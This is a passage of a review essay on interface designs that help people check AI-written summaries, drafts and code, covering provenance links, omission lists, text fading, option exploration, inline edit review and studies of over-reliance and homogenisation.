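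Explanations did less well. Jain and colleagues found that raters over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdicts, but not when they saw only its search results and the evidence it had selected. With those results and evidence shown for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar contrast when people judged AI answers about documents. Compared with people who had only the PDF, those who also got an AI explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors. Those who got the retrieved passages accepted fewer answers, but tended to under-rely on the AI.

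These results support showing people evidence rather than verdicts, but an AI still chooses the evidence. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker splits each sentence into claims, decides what to search for and picks the quotations. A rater who sees only the quotations can't tell what a different search would have found. If someone asked such a checker about the twin rates, it might well find the same web page and confirm every figure. Glassman and colleagues add that users can't rely on an AI to decide which of its choices they need to see, because it can be confidently wrong about that too.

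Alternatives supplied by the AI have the same weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A second option can show users that there was a choice, but it does not help much if both options are bad.

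Such aids may also become less useful as people gain experience. As Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Findings from an audit of how beginners use an interface may therefore no longer apply to the same people a few months later.

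## Designing summaries that readers can check

Readers can check a summary only against its source, and how an interface presents the two affects which errors they can find. A general citation names a document or page, so the reader has to find the relevant passage. A provenance link connects a phrase in the summary to the source passage it is based on, and highlights that passage when the reader points at the phrase. An interface can also show the original text with the less important words faded to grey, instead of a separate summary.

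| Error | Summary with general citations | Summary with phrase-level links | Original text with faded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The reader must search the source for something that isn't there | The phrase has no link, or its link leads to a passage that contradicts it | Cannot occur, because the software adds no words |
| Misrepresentation | The reader must find the passage and compare the wording | The original wording appears next to the paraphrase | The wording stays the same, but a skimmer may miss a faded "not" or "may" |
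| Omission | The summary offers nothing to look up | The summary offers nothing to point at | The words are still on the page, in grey |

Links do little to reveal omissions because each one starts from something in the summary. If the judge in the getaway case had opened every link, she would have found genuine passages that supported the summary, but not the threat on page 140. Checking the links would probably have made her more confident in the summary.

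### Linking each phrase to its source

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports a test of phrase-level links on doctors' notes. The interface shows an AI-written summary next to the note, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching words in the note. In one case, the summary stated that the doctor had requested extra tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked line described the patient's hypertension as stable and contained no order for such tests.

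GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into small claims and then links each claim to a relevant passage in the note. Because the model picks these passages after writing the summary, they aren't necessarily the ones it drew on. Medical experts checked 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

Twenty people completed the study, most of them recruited from an advisory council of patients and their families. They answered eight questions, each about a different note and its summary, and had links for half of the questions. Four of the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, which either contradicted the note or added information that wasn't in it. Experts had verified the other four. Participants had to select all the correct options out of five, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

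| Result | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the summary contained hallucinations | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers when experts had verified the summary | 90% | 75% |
| Average time per question when the summary contained hallucinations | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Average time per question overall | 1.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The difference for verified summaries could be due to chance, but the difference for faulty ones is far too large to be. Without links, people got seven out of eight questions on faulty summaries wrong, even though they could consult the note. They were also about as confident as the people with links.

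However, the questions directed participants to the faulty parts of the summaries. The experiment shows that links help readers resolve an error once they have a reason to look into it, but it does not show how often they would find one when reading for their own purposes. It also did not test omissions.

The interface gives readers some help finding omissions. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that is linked to the summary, so any unmarked passage is probably missing from the summary. This could work well for a 300-word note, a typical length in the study. But a one-page summary of a 300-page file has to leave out nearly everything. If it left out a threat mentioned in the file, the threat would be one unmarked passage among thousands.

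### Listing what an answer leaves out

A system can instead try to pick out the omissions that matter. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for asking a chatbot about scientific papers. The tool breaks the papers and the chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them. Teal cards show claims that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

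The red cards let a reader see an omission without suspecting one first, but only if the AI has extracted the omitted claim from the paper and classified it as relevant to the question. In tests of the extraction step, the software recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of the claims in a set that another language model had generated. If the judge used such a tool to ask how the robbery happened, the software might not classify a threat to the driver's family as relevant.

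Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. In each of two tasks, participants had about 20 minutes to edit a roughly 300-word AI-written text on four papers about Mars exploration. They did one task with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked a sentence in the chatbot's answer.

Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, against 4.22 with the ordinary interface). They didn't edit the text any more heavily, though. The study measured reliance as

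*R* = 1 − *d* / *n*

where *d* is the number of words that the participant added, removed or replaced, and *n* the number of words in the longer of the two versions, ignoring very common words. A score of 1 means that she changed nothing. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This score measures editing, so it can't distinguish over-reliance from appropriate reliance. Someone who checks a draft carefully and finds it correct scores 1, and so does someone who never reads it. Adding "not" to a false sentence may be the most important correction in the text, but it hardly changes the score. The cards also described the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so to use a red card, participants had to work out whether the draft had the same gap and then fill it.

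Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing. One is that the unfamiliar interface took time and attention away from the text. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, which probably added to the time pressure. But participants reported almost the same workload with both interfaces. None had a longer session, so it is unclear whether more time would have made a difference.

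Another suggestion is that the cards reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects on editing cancelled out. If so, the participants who trusted the AI least should have edited the most. They did with the ordinary interface, where the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Correlations from 26 people are imprecise, but these count against that explanation. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also wonder whether participants trusted PaperTrail itself because it showed the AI's faults so openly, but they didn't measure that trust separately.

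The researchers' most convincing explanation is that checking took more effort than it seemed to be worth. PaperTrail probably made people think errors were more likely, but its complexity may also have made each check take more effort. The participants also had little to lose from missing an error, since they were unpaid volunteers editing a text for a study. One didn't believe everything the AI told them, but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand."

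Both interfaces showed sources, so comparing them doesn't test whether sources help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a more direct test by Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied micro decisions. Explanations tended to make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had results in the same direction. A summary should therefore come with the passages it is based on, not with the AI's reasons for choosing them.

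Kim and colleagues also identified inconsistencies as a sign that an answer is unreliable. A phrase-level link can reveal an inconsistency by putting a claim next to the passage that contradicts it.

### Fading the less important words

Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, avoid omissions by keeping the whole document on the screen. They call their method grammar-preserving text saliency modulation. Saliency is how much something stands out, and the method adjusts it by making some words paler than others. It handles one paragraph at a time:

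1. The software asks a language model, GPT-4, to delete words that add little to the paragraph's meaning, keep it readable, and not add or change any words. It makes this request eight times.
2. It compares each reply with the paragraph, removes any words that the model added and restores any that it replaced.
3. It scores the eight results and keeps the best one.
4. It sends that version back to the model and repeats the process until none of the eight replies deletes anything.
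5. It displays the original paragraph. The words that the model cut first are in the lightest grey, those it cut later are darker, and those it never cut are black. Even the lightest grey is meant to be legible.

The score in step 3 is an average of four measures, each between 0 and 1:

*Q* = (*S* + *F* + *P* + *G*) / 4

*S* measures how close the shortened version is in meaning to the original paragraph, and *F* measures how close its length is to 85% of the previous version. *P* is higher when the model adds or replaces fewer words, and *G* is GPT-4's grade for grammar. The overall score is an average of these measures, so a version with imperfect grammar can still rank first if it does well on the others. Because *S* measures overall similarity, it may fall very little when the model cuts one small but decisive word.

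Suppose the getaway driver's file contains the sentence "The defendant, who had worked as a plumber for eleven years, reluctantly agreed to drive the car after two men threatened his family." The software might process it like this:

| Round | Words cut | Sentence that remains | Colour of the cut words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "for eleven years" | The defendant, who had worked as a plumber, reluctantly agreed to drive the car after two men threatened his family. | Light grey |
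| 2 | "who had worked as a plumber", "reluctantly" | The defendant agreed to drive the car after two men threatened his family. | Medium grey |
| 3 | "after two men threatened his family" | The defendant agreed to drive the car. | Dark grey |

The last sentence stays black. Each version is grammatical, so the judge can easily read at whatever level of detail she likes. In this example, the AI wrongly treats the threat as a detail, as the summariser did. But the threat is still in the sentence, so she can see it without opening anything or having to suspect that something is missing.

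Gu and colleagues tested the method on 18 people fluent in English, recruited through university mailing lists. The participants read three passages of about 450 words from practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, and answered four questions on each. One passage was in plain text, one used the grammar-preserving method, and one used a simpler technique from earlier research that faded words according to how common they were. Participants had up to ten minutes per passage and were told to work as fast as they could.

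| Display | Average time | Score compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-preserving fading | 8 min 7 s | Significantly higher |
| Plain text | 9 min 15 s | |
| Fading by word frequency | 9 min 30 s | Significantly lower |

The abstract reports only that people answered the questions more efficiently, but Glassman and colleagues claim in a later paper that both accuracy and speed improved. The results support both gains, though the evidence for speed is better. In a preliminary study with 18 other people, where a person selected and corrected the model's cuts, readers of the faded text were again more than a minute faster than readers of plain text. They also got about half a question more right out of four, but the difference was not statistically significant.

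Participants found the grammar-preserving display less mentally demanding than plain text and were more willing to use it in future. They also saw it next to a version made without the grammar requirements. Fifteen of the 18 noticed a difference, and all 15 preferred the grammatical version. This comparison measured only preferences, so it doesn't show that grammar caused the gains in speed or accuracy.

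Participants scored worse with word-frequency fading than with plain text, which casts doubt on the claim that readers can recover from bad fading. Every word was still on the page, and participants could tell that the fading was badly chosen. They rated it an average of 2.4 out of 7 for making sense, compared with 5.9 for the grammar-preserving method. Bad fading can evidently harm comprehension even when readers recognize it.

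Gu and colleagues consider their method resilient, partly because one participant noticed and disliked that it had faded some transition words. This shows that a reader can notice the fading, but not how often readers do. The study didn't test whether readers would notice if the AI wrongly faded a decisive detail.

### What lawyers thought of faded text

Swoopes and colleagues demonstrated the method to 22 legal professionals, who had worked in law for an average of 16.5 years. Among those who compared it with AI-written summaries, ten preferred the faded text and four preferred the summaries. Those who favoured fading liked being able to see the context. One complained that with generated summaries, "I don't know what got left out".

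Some objections were serious. Several participants worried about small words that change the meaning of a legal text, such as "at least", or "must" rather than "may". One called the tool "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. Another would use it only to refresh their memory after a first reading. A participant who preferred summaries found the grey words hard to ignore and kept trying to read everything, which would cancel out any time saved.

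Lawyers must read every word of a contract that a client is about to sign. But 15 of the 22 participants said they often or very often relied on skimming when they read long documents, so they already skip words. The interviews don't show whether the AI chooses better words to skip than a skimming lawyer would. Nearly all the participants watched a demonstration instead of using the tool, and the sample texts came from research on human-computer interaction, not law. Their preferences suggest what lawyers might adopt, but they aren't evidence of what would make lawyers more accurate.

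### Choosing a design

For a short document, the original text is usually the best thing to show, with or without fading, because checking a summary can take longer than reading its source. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked medical experts to validate and correct summaries of about 150 words, along with their links to source notes of about 300 words. Each summary typically took 10 to 25 minutes. A linked summary still makes sense if the reader would struggle with the original, as many patients do with medical jargon. Some participants started from the doctor's note and used the links to look up the plain wording in the summary.

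Fading still leaves a lot to read when a file is long. If a 300-page file has 300 words per page and the judge reads 250 words a minute, reading all of it takes six hours. Fading saved participants about 12% of their time on the GRE passages. A 12% saving here would be about 43 minutes, which leaves her with more than five hours of reading. She could go much faster by reading only the words left in black, but she would then depend on the AI's selection almost as much as with a summary.

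A summary with phrase-level links is therefore the better starting point for a long document, provided that it isn't the only thing readers see. They can use the links to find the most important parts of the file and read those in full, perhaps with fading. The interface should also list substantial passages that the summary doesn't cover, with a few of their original words, so that readers have some chance of noticing an omission. This list will miss things too, so somebody still has to read the whole file if one missed fact could change a prison sentence.

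People can rarely read everything in a large collection, and they often want to know how the documents differ. Swoopes and colleagues also demonstrated AbstractExplorer, which lines up sentences that play the same role in different documents and keeps their original wording. Participants thought it would suit contracts and collections of standard clauses, but some doubted that it would work for memos, which vary more in style. Comparing documents this way can reveal omissions. If 39 of 40 contracts limit the supplier's liability, the gap in the fortieth should stand out. However, the display crowds the screen, and one participant wanted to see fewer results at once. For questions about a handful of papers, a list of omitted claims like PaperTrail's is worth trying, preferably in a simpler interface.

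Links in a summary of any length can also give unwarranted reassurance to readers who never open them. A link to an irrelevant passage looks the same as a link to a supporting one until the reader opens it. If a summary makes 20 claims and one is false, a reader who opens three links at random has only a 15% chance of checking the false claim, but may believe she has checked the whole summary.

PaperTrail's participants clicked on its source features about 12 times per task on average, but this varied widely between people. One participant admitted to reading none of the papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some of them because they had rushed through the tasks without using the tool's features. Excluding such people is reasonable in a study of how well the features work, but it leaves out the people whom unopened links might mislead.

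For *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people who had tried mock-ups of AI summarisers. One participant hesitated to make big changes to a summary because it felt like going against the AI. Another wanted to see which parts of the article the summary had emphasised.

Designers can reduce the danger by showing the passages behind the most important claims next to the summary, without requiring a click. A phrase with no supporting passage should carry an explicit warning. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' design, the only sign is a missing pale blue highlight, which readers can easily overlook.

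## Designing support for ideas and drafts

Unlike a summary, an opening paragraph or a product idea has no source to check it against. No version is objectively correct, so a writer can judge one only by comparing it with others she might have used. A chat window gives her little to compare, because the AI has already made every choice her prompt left open.

*Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks for a story about a rabbit and gets a curious, adventurous rabbit in a meadow. She realises she doesn't want an adventurous hero and asks for a reserved one. The next few stories may have different settings, but they all have a reserved hero, and it may not occur to her to try a third personality. Researchers call it fixation when people settle on an early idea and refine it without exploring others.

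### What people notice when they compare versions

Variation theory explains why people overlook a feature that never varies, and it also implies that they notice a feature best when only that feature varies. Suppose a resident wants her council to do something about the traffic outside a primary school. She gives an AI system her notes and gets three versions of an opening paragraph.

| Version | Text | Change from version 1 |
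|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council should close Mill Lane to cars at school times. Drivers hit two children there last year. | |
| 2 | The council should close Mill Lane to cars all day. Drivers hit two children there last year. | Claim |
| 3 | The council must stop stalling and close Mill Lane to cars at school times. In a survey, 84% of parents supported a closure. | Tone and evidence |

If she had seen only version 1, she might have sent it without thinking about the hours. Comparing it with version 2 makes it clear that "at school times" is a choice. Version 3 changes two things at once, so if she prefers it, she can't easily tell whether she likes the anger or the survey. She may not realise that she could have one without the other.

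The difference between "at school times" and "all day" is alignable, meaning that it is between corresponding parts of two similar things. Glassman and colleagues cite research by Gentner and Markman, who found that people identify more differences, and subtler ones, between similar objects than dissimilar ones. If the resident's third version had been a poem about road safety, she would easily have seen that it was different but learned little about her own paragraph.

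The theory also predicts that she will miss what the three versions have in common. Each is a request to the council to close the road, with no mention of a crossing or a lower speed limit. In an experiment by Dow and colleagues, people who gave feedback on two prototypes commented on the differences and neglected the choices that both shared. They may have assumed that the designer didn't want comments on the shared choices, or the differences may have taken up their attention. In either case, showing alternatives can make the shared choices harder to question. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because versions that differ more cover more of the possibilities but are harder to compare.

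### Marking what many outputs share

Writing tools that offer alternatives usually offer only a few. Glassman and colleagues warn that people may then focus on some options without realising that others were available, unless the designer chooses the set carefully. They cite a 2020 paper by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*.

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, tried showing dozens of complete outputs at once. Their software finds sentences that play the same part in different outputs, and gives each group of such sentences its own colour. A second display lists the sentences of a group under one another and greys out the words that repeat. To decide which sentences belong together, the software scores the similarity of every pair, *X* and *Y*, as

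*S* = (*n*<sub>XY</sub> + *n*<sub>YX</sub>) / (|*X*| + |*Y*|)

where *n*<sub>XY</sub> is the number of words in *X* that also appear in *Y*, *n*<sub>YX</sub> the reverse, and |*X*| and |*Y*| the lengths of the sentences in words. It groups sentences that score high enough and come at a similar point in their outputs. The opening sentences of the resident's first two versions have 11 and 10 words and share eight, so they score 16/21, or 0.76. The score takes no account of meaning and would still be fairly high if one version said "open" instead of "close". That is an advantage here, because a writer ought to see two sentences together if they differ only in one decisive word.

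In an experiment, 24 graduate students used this interface and a plain list of outputs. For one task, they chose the best of nine AI-written versions of an email and edited it. The interface did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, and they disagreed about which display was easier. Nine emails take only a few minutes to read, so the students may not have needed help.

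In the other task, the students looked for differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more with the new interface, but they also spent longer on the task (9.7 minutes against 8.8), which may explain part of the gain. This is good evidence that marking shared and differing parts helps people understand a large set of texts. It isn't evidence that the marking helps people write better, and there was no such benefit in the email task, which involved writing.

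Gero and colleagues also watched people use the interface for their own work. One participant discovered that her prompt failed once in 50 attempts, often enough to break the web application she had planned. Another assembled a better outline by picking the best version of each sentence. But a writer who generated poems and stories got no highlighting in the coloured view because the texts shared too little wording. A participant studying trademark disputes found that sentences lost their meaning when the software separated them from their context. *Evalet* (2025) proposes a display that extracts fragments from many outputs according to their function and maps those fragments instead of whole texts. This might help with texts that share few words, but users would also have to judge whether the software had classified each fragment correctly.

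### Laying out options along named dimensions

Luminate, the system that Suh and colleagues built, plans the variation before it generates anything:

1. A language model lists dimensions on which answers to the user's prompt could differ, such as the mood or setting of a story, with several values for each.
2. The software picks one value at random for every dimension, and repeats this for each text it is going to produce.
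3. The model writes each text to its own specification.
4. The interface shows the texts as dots. If the user chooses one or two dimensions as axes, the dots move to the matching values.

As the user zooms in, a dot becomes a title, then keywords, a summary and finally the full text. She can also add her own dimension or ask for more texts like one she has found.

Fourteen professional writers used Luminate for up to 25 minutes each on stories, poems, advertising copy and similar tasks. All 14 agreed that it helped them discover new content, and ten preferred it to ChatGPT for creative writing. The study had no control condition, so these are the writers' opinions of a tool its developers had just taught them to use. Eight of the writers then had access to it for about two weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming. One, with more than 30 years' experience, found Luminate most useful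 when starting from a blank page and ChatGPT more useful once he had an idea to build on.

The dimensions may have helped more than the map. All the writers agreed that the dimensions made them reflect on what mattered for their task, and one said she had never thought about the level of empathy in her text. But on average they chose dimensions for arranging the dots only 1.8 times, and at least one never did.

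Several writers found 40 texts per prompt overwhelming. Each text could be up to 150 words long, so reading all 40 at 250 words a minute could take 24 minutes, nearly the whole session. On average, the writers entered 4.3 prompts and explored 13.8 texts, or about 8% of the 172 that those prompts would have produced. A newer model than the study's text-davinci-003 would write better stories, but 40 of them would take just as long to read.

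Even 40 texts are a tiny sample of the possibilities. The study allowed up to five dimensions with eight values each and three with five levels each, which makes

8<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>3</sup> = 4,096,000

combinations. Forty texts are enough to show nearly every value of any one dimension, but not how the values combine. If the user crosses two of the eight-value dimensions, more than half of the 64 combinations will usually be empty. The list of dimensions is also an AI choice. If it leaves out point of view, for example, the texts may all have the same narrator, and the user is back in the position of the resident whose three paragraphs all ask for a road closure.

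More options therefore help most early on, when the writer doesn't yet know what she wants and a wide range can reveal decisions she hadn't considered. Later, she needs two or three close variants of the passage she is working on. Tools can also start by showing fewer and simpler texts, as two of the writers suggested. Some of Gero and colleagues' participants looked over a large set first and then wanted to focus on a few.

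### Leaving ideas unfinished

An interface can also leave part of the work to the user. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found in an experiment that AI help during ideation increased fixation, and they proposed partly completed or blurred output as a remedy. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), who cite this experiment in *Drag or Traction*, tried something similar with six designers. The designers had seven minutes per task to come up with products to help students, for instance with planning their future. They saw ideas from GPT-4o in four forms, always in this order: complete, with every second word hidden, one word at a time, and as a cryptic metaphor.

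Some of the designers made good use of the obstacles. They picked out keywords from the broken text and worked on their own ideas while the slow text appeared. A metaphor about a labyrinth made one designer think of a maze, and then of a game. Another said of the cryptic ideas, "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it."

Two of the six designers disliked the unfinished ideas. One of them had copied the AI's text word for word when it was complete, and found the other versions "just annoying". Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need such obstacles are the least likely to accept them, which is plausible but based on very few people. The reactions to the metaphors are also hard to interpret, because the metaphors always came last, when the designers may have been tired. The study looked at how designers responded and didn't establish whether their ideas were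 better or more varied.

Unfinished output also hides some of the AI's choices. If every second word is missing, the user can't tell exactly what the AI suggested, let alone judge it. This hardly matters for a product idea she will rework anyway, but it would be a serious fault in a draft that contains facts. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining to users why the output is incomplete and letting them switch the effect off. They also suggest adding a button to reveal what a metaphor means.

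### Reviewing edits one by one

A writer with a draft usually wants help changing it. A chatbot typically returns a complete new version, so she has to find the changes herself. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals for *Beyond the Chat*. Most merged the chatbot's suggestions into their drafts by hand, but 17% said they copied the whole new version.

Laban and colleagues built InkSync, an editor that places each suggested change in the draft, with deleted words in red and new ones in green. The writer accepts or dismisses each change individually. The language model, GPT-4, must also label any edit that adds information to the document. The editor then displays a warning and can suggest web searches for checking the new facts. A model can usually detect whether a claim was already in the draft, even though it may not be able to verify the claim. In a sample of 200 edits,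 GPT-4's labels agreed with a manual check 97.5% of the time.

The first experiment tested the editing tools without the warnings. Its 52 participants corrected emails from an imaginary travel agency and added recommendations to suit the recipient. Each participant used three of six interfaces.

| Interface | Typos and informal phrases left | Recommendations added | Suggestions easy to integrate (1–5) |
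|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | |
| Chat, with replies in a separate panel | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Chat, with edits placed in the draft | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Help with passages that the writer selects | 12.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Automatic checks for typos and tone | 7.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| All the editing tools together | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Comparing the two chat interfaces is the best test of showing edits in place. Participants found edits much easier to integrate when they appeared in the draft. The emails were also slightly better, but these differences are only about as large as their margins of error. Most of the improvement in typos and tone came from the automatic checks, which run without a request from the writer.

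Errors still got through when people saw each change separately. When Laban and colleagues checked emails from this experiment, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. In a second experiment, participants accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with the warnings and searches. A later audit, in which the software highlighted all the AI-written text in the finished document, found at most 73% of the inaccurate edits.

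The warnings concern added information, but an edit can do harm without adding any. If the AI cut "at school times" from the resident's first sentence to shorten it, she would be asking for a much larger closure. The deleted words would appear in red but might not trigger a warning. Reviewing edits one by one also takes patience. InkSync has an "Accept All" button for suggestions from the chat, and a writer who presses it is no better off than one who copies a whole new draft.

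Edits shown in place let writers see what the AI changed, but not what else it could have written. InkSync displays only one suggestion at a time for any passage, though writers can select text and ask for three to five alternatives.

### How much of a suggestion ends up in the text

Writers can also absorb a suggestion without accepting it word for word. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this in an experiment with 47 people, who read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed two writing tasks. In the analysis task, participants evaluated a character's decision. In the other, which the researchers classed as synthesis, they rewrote the last scene from the point of view of Jimmy, a policeman who discovers that his old friend is a wanted man. Each participant had an AI suggestion for only one task. The suggestion was a complete answer for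 the analysis and a five-step outline with a short note on what to explore for the scene.

The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for its task, even when the participant hadn't seen it. This shows how much overlap to expect simply because both texts are about the same story. They used four measures, of which the simplest is the Jaccard similarity:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

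One of the four measures is word overlap, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The other three compare structure (based on words and their grammatical classes), meaning, and whether the texts are positive or negative about the same things.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Analysis: did not see full answer | Analysis: saw full answer | Scene: did not see outline | Scene: saw outline |
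|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

In the analysis task, participants who saw the full answer wrote texts significantly closer to it in words, structure and sentiment. In the scene task, their texts were significantly closer only in sentiment. Their texts were also closer in meaning in both tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. Welzel and Vincent ran many related tests and treat the results as exploratory, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single figure.

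The task may explain why outlines appeared to influence writers less than full answers did, since the full answer always came with the analysis and the outline always came with the scene. The measures may also miss an outline's influence. This outline has fewer than 60 words, and a writer could follow all five of its steps, including the ending, while using hardly any of those words. The participants' own accounts suggest something like this happened. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had the outline and 15 had the full answer, although the two groups were about the same size.

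Most participants described the influence as help with direction rather than wording. Of the 47 participants, 28 said they would have written something different without the suggestion. The suggestions didn't reliably save time or effort. Participants with AI took three to five minutes longer on average than those who wrote the scene unaided, though this may be due to chance. Those who had the outline also reported significantly more effort than the unaided writers.

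These results are about adoption, which Welzel and Vincent distinguish from over-reliance. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and quality, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. Adoption is a problem when writers don't know how much they have adopted, when the task is meant to give them practice in reasoning for themselves, or when the finished text misrepresents what they think.

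Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers how similar their draft is to the AI text they have consulted. Writers paste in the AI text, and bars at the side of the screen change as they type. Four university students tried it while writing three paragraphs on topics of their own. One found it helpful to see a bar jump after pasting in AI text. Another tried to make the bars go down. A third was reassured that the similarity in structure was lower than expected, and the fourth decided they could rely on the AI more.

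A study of four students can demonstrate the idea but can't show that the editor improves anyone's writing. The bars also share a weakness with the measures behind them, because a student who paraphrases an AI-written argument can lower the similarity of the wording without doing any more thinking. Welzel and Vincent warn against treating low similarity as a sign of good writing.

### When everyone uses the same model

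Welzel and Vincent compared each text with a suggestion, not with what other participants wrote. But if many writers move towards the same suggestion, their texts will tend to become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. A simple model shows why. Suppose writer *i* would have chosen a tone *x*<sub>i</sub> on a scale from 0 (calm) to 10 (angry), and that a suggestion with tone *s* pulls her a fraction *a* of the way towards it. The tone of her text is then

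*y*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − *a*)*x*<sub>i</sub> + *a* *s*

and the gap between any two writers shrinks to (1 − *a*) times what it was. If one resident would have written at 2 and another at 8, and a suggestion at 5 pulls both of them halfway, they end up at 3.5 and 6.5. Neither letter need be any worse, but the gap between them has halved.

In everyday use, people don't all get the same suggestion. If each writer's suggestion reflects her own notes and opinions, following it need not make her writing more like other people's. The degree of homogenisation therefore depends on how varied the model's suggestions are. Suh and colleagues argue that simply asking a model for several outputs tends to produce similar ones. Welzel and Vincent cite research by Mieczkowski and colleagues that found a positive slant in AI-generated communication, which would push many writers in the same direction.

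A longer list of options does not solve this, because the same model writes all of them. One of the professional writers believed that AI could go "1,000 or 1,000,000 ways different" from a person's own context. AI can surprise an individual, but 14 writers may each be surprised by the same idea. Researchers can't detect this by asking each writer separately whether they discovered something new.

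Designers could bring in material from outside the model, such as passages by human authors or the user's own first attempt. If the resident wrote a rough paragraph before she saw the AI's, the interface could line it up with the AI's three. If hers asked for a crossing, she would notice that every AI version asks for a closure. The studies described here did not test this arrangement, and it would take more effort than many people want to put into a letter. The resident also has little reason to worry about homogenisation. If the AI's paragraph is better than hers, she may do well to send it, even if 40 of her neighbours send much the same one. The council is worse off, because it receives 41 letters in favour of a closure and may never learn that some of the senders would have preferred a crossing.

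## Designing code suggestions that programmers can check

Programmers accept short code suggestions that do something other than what they wanted, even though these should be among the easiest kinds of AI output to check. A programmer can read a short suggestion in one sitting and run it to see whether it works, which a writer can't do with a paragraph.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool for a function that removes duplicates from a list. She doesn't mention the order of the remaining items, and at least three reasonable programs fit her request.

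| Python code | What it keeps | Result for [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | The first copy of each value | [3, 1, 2] |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(xs[::-1]))[::-1]` | The last copy of each value | [1, 3, 2] |
| `sorted(set(xs))` | One copy of each value, in ascending order | [1, 2, 3] |

If the numbers stand for customers in the order they phoned, only the first program puts customer 3 first in the queue. The second moves customer 3 behind customer 1 because he phoned again, and the third sorts by customer number instead of call order. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses the same kind of ambiguity in an experiment on code models. It pairs three input lists with two sets of expected outputs that differ in order but fit the same description.

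### Why visible code can go unjudged

Code can look right for reasons that have little to do with what it does. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who chose a suggestion partly because of its comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. The opening comment said that the code broke ties alphabetically, but the code did not.

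Programmers' confidence in their own checking may not be a good guide to how thoroughly they check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program with AI, found that this confidence was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported. Confidence was higher among those who trusted the tool and those who felt able to do the task alone. The number of methods is only a rough measure of thoroughness, because a person can check thoroughly with just one.

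The programmer in the example also sees only one of the three programs. `sorted(set(xs))` is valid Python and does remove duplicates, so nothing about it prompts her to think about order. Asking for more suggestions may not help. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) observed programmers using an assistant that offered up to five complete versions of a piece of code. When the same pattern kept appearing, some concluded that it was "standard procedure" or "the only true way to do this". But one model had written all the versions, so the repetition was not independent evidence for that conclusion.

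Finally, the text of a program doesn't directly show what it does, so to find out by reading what the code does to [3, 1, 3, 2], she has to work through it in her head. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that 32 beginners struggled to predict what AI-written functions would output for particular inputs. A more experienced participant in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study also said they had to "try to visualize it in [their] mind."

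### Highlighting the code most likely to need changes

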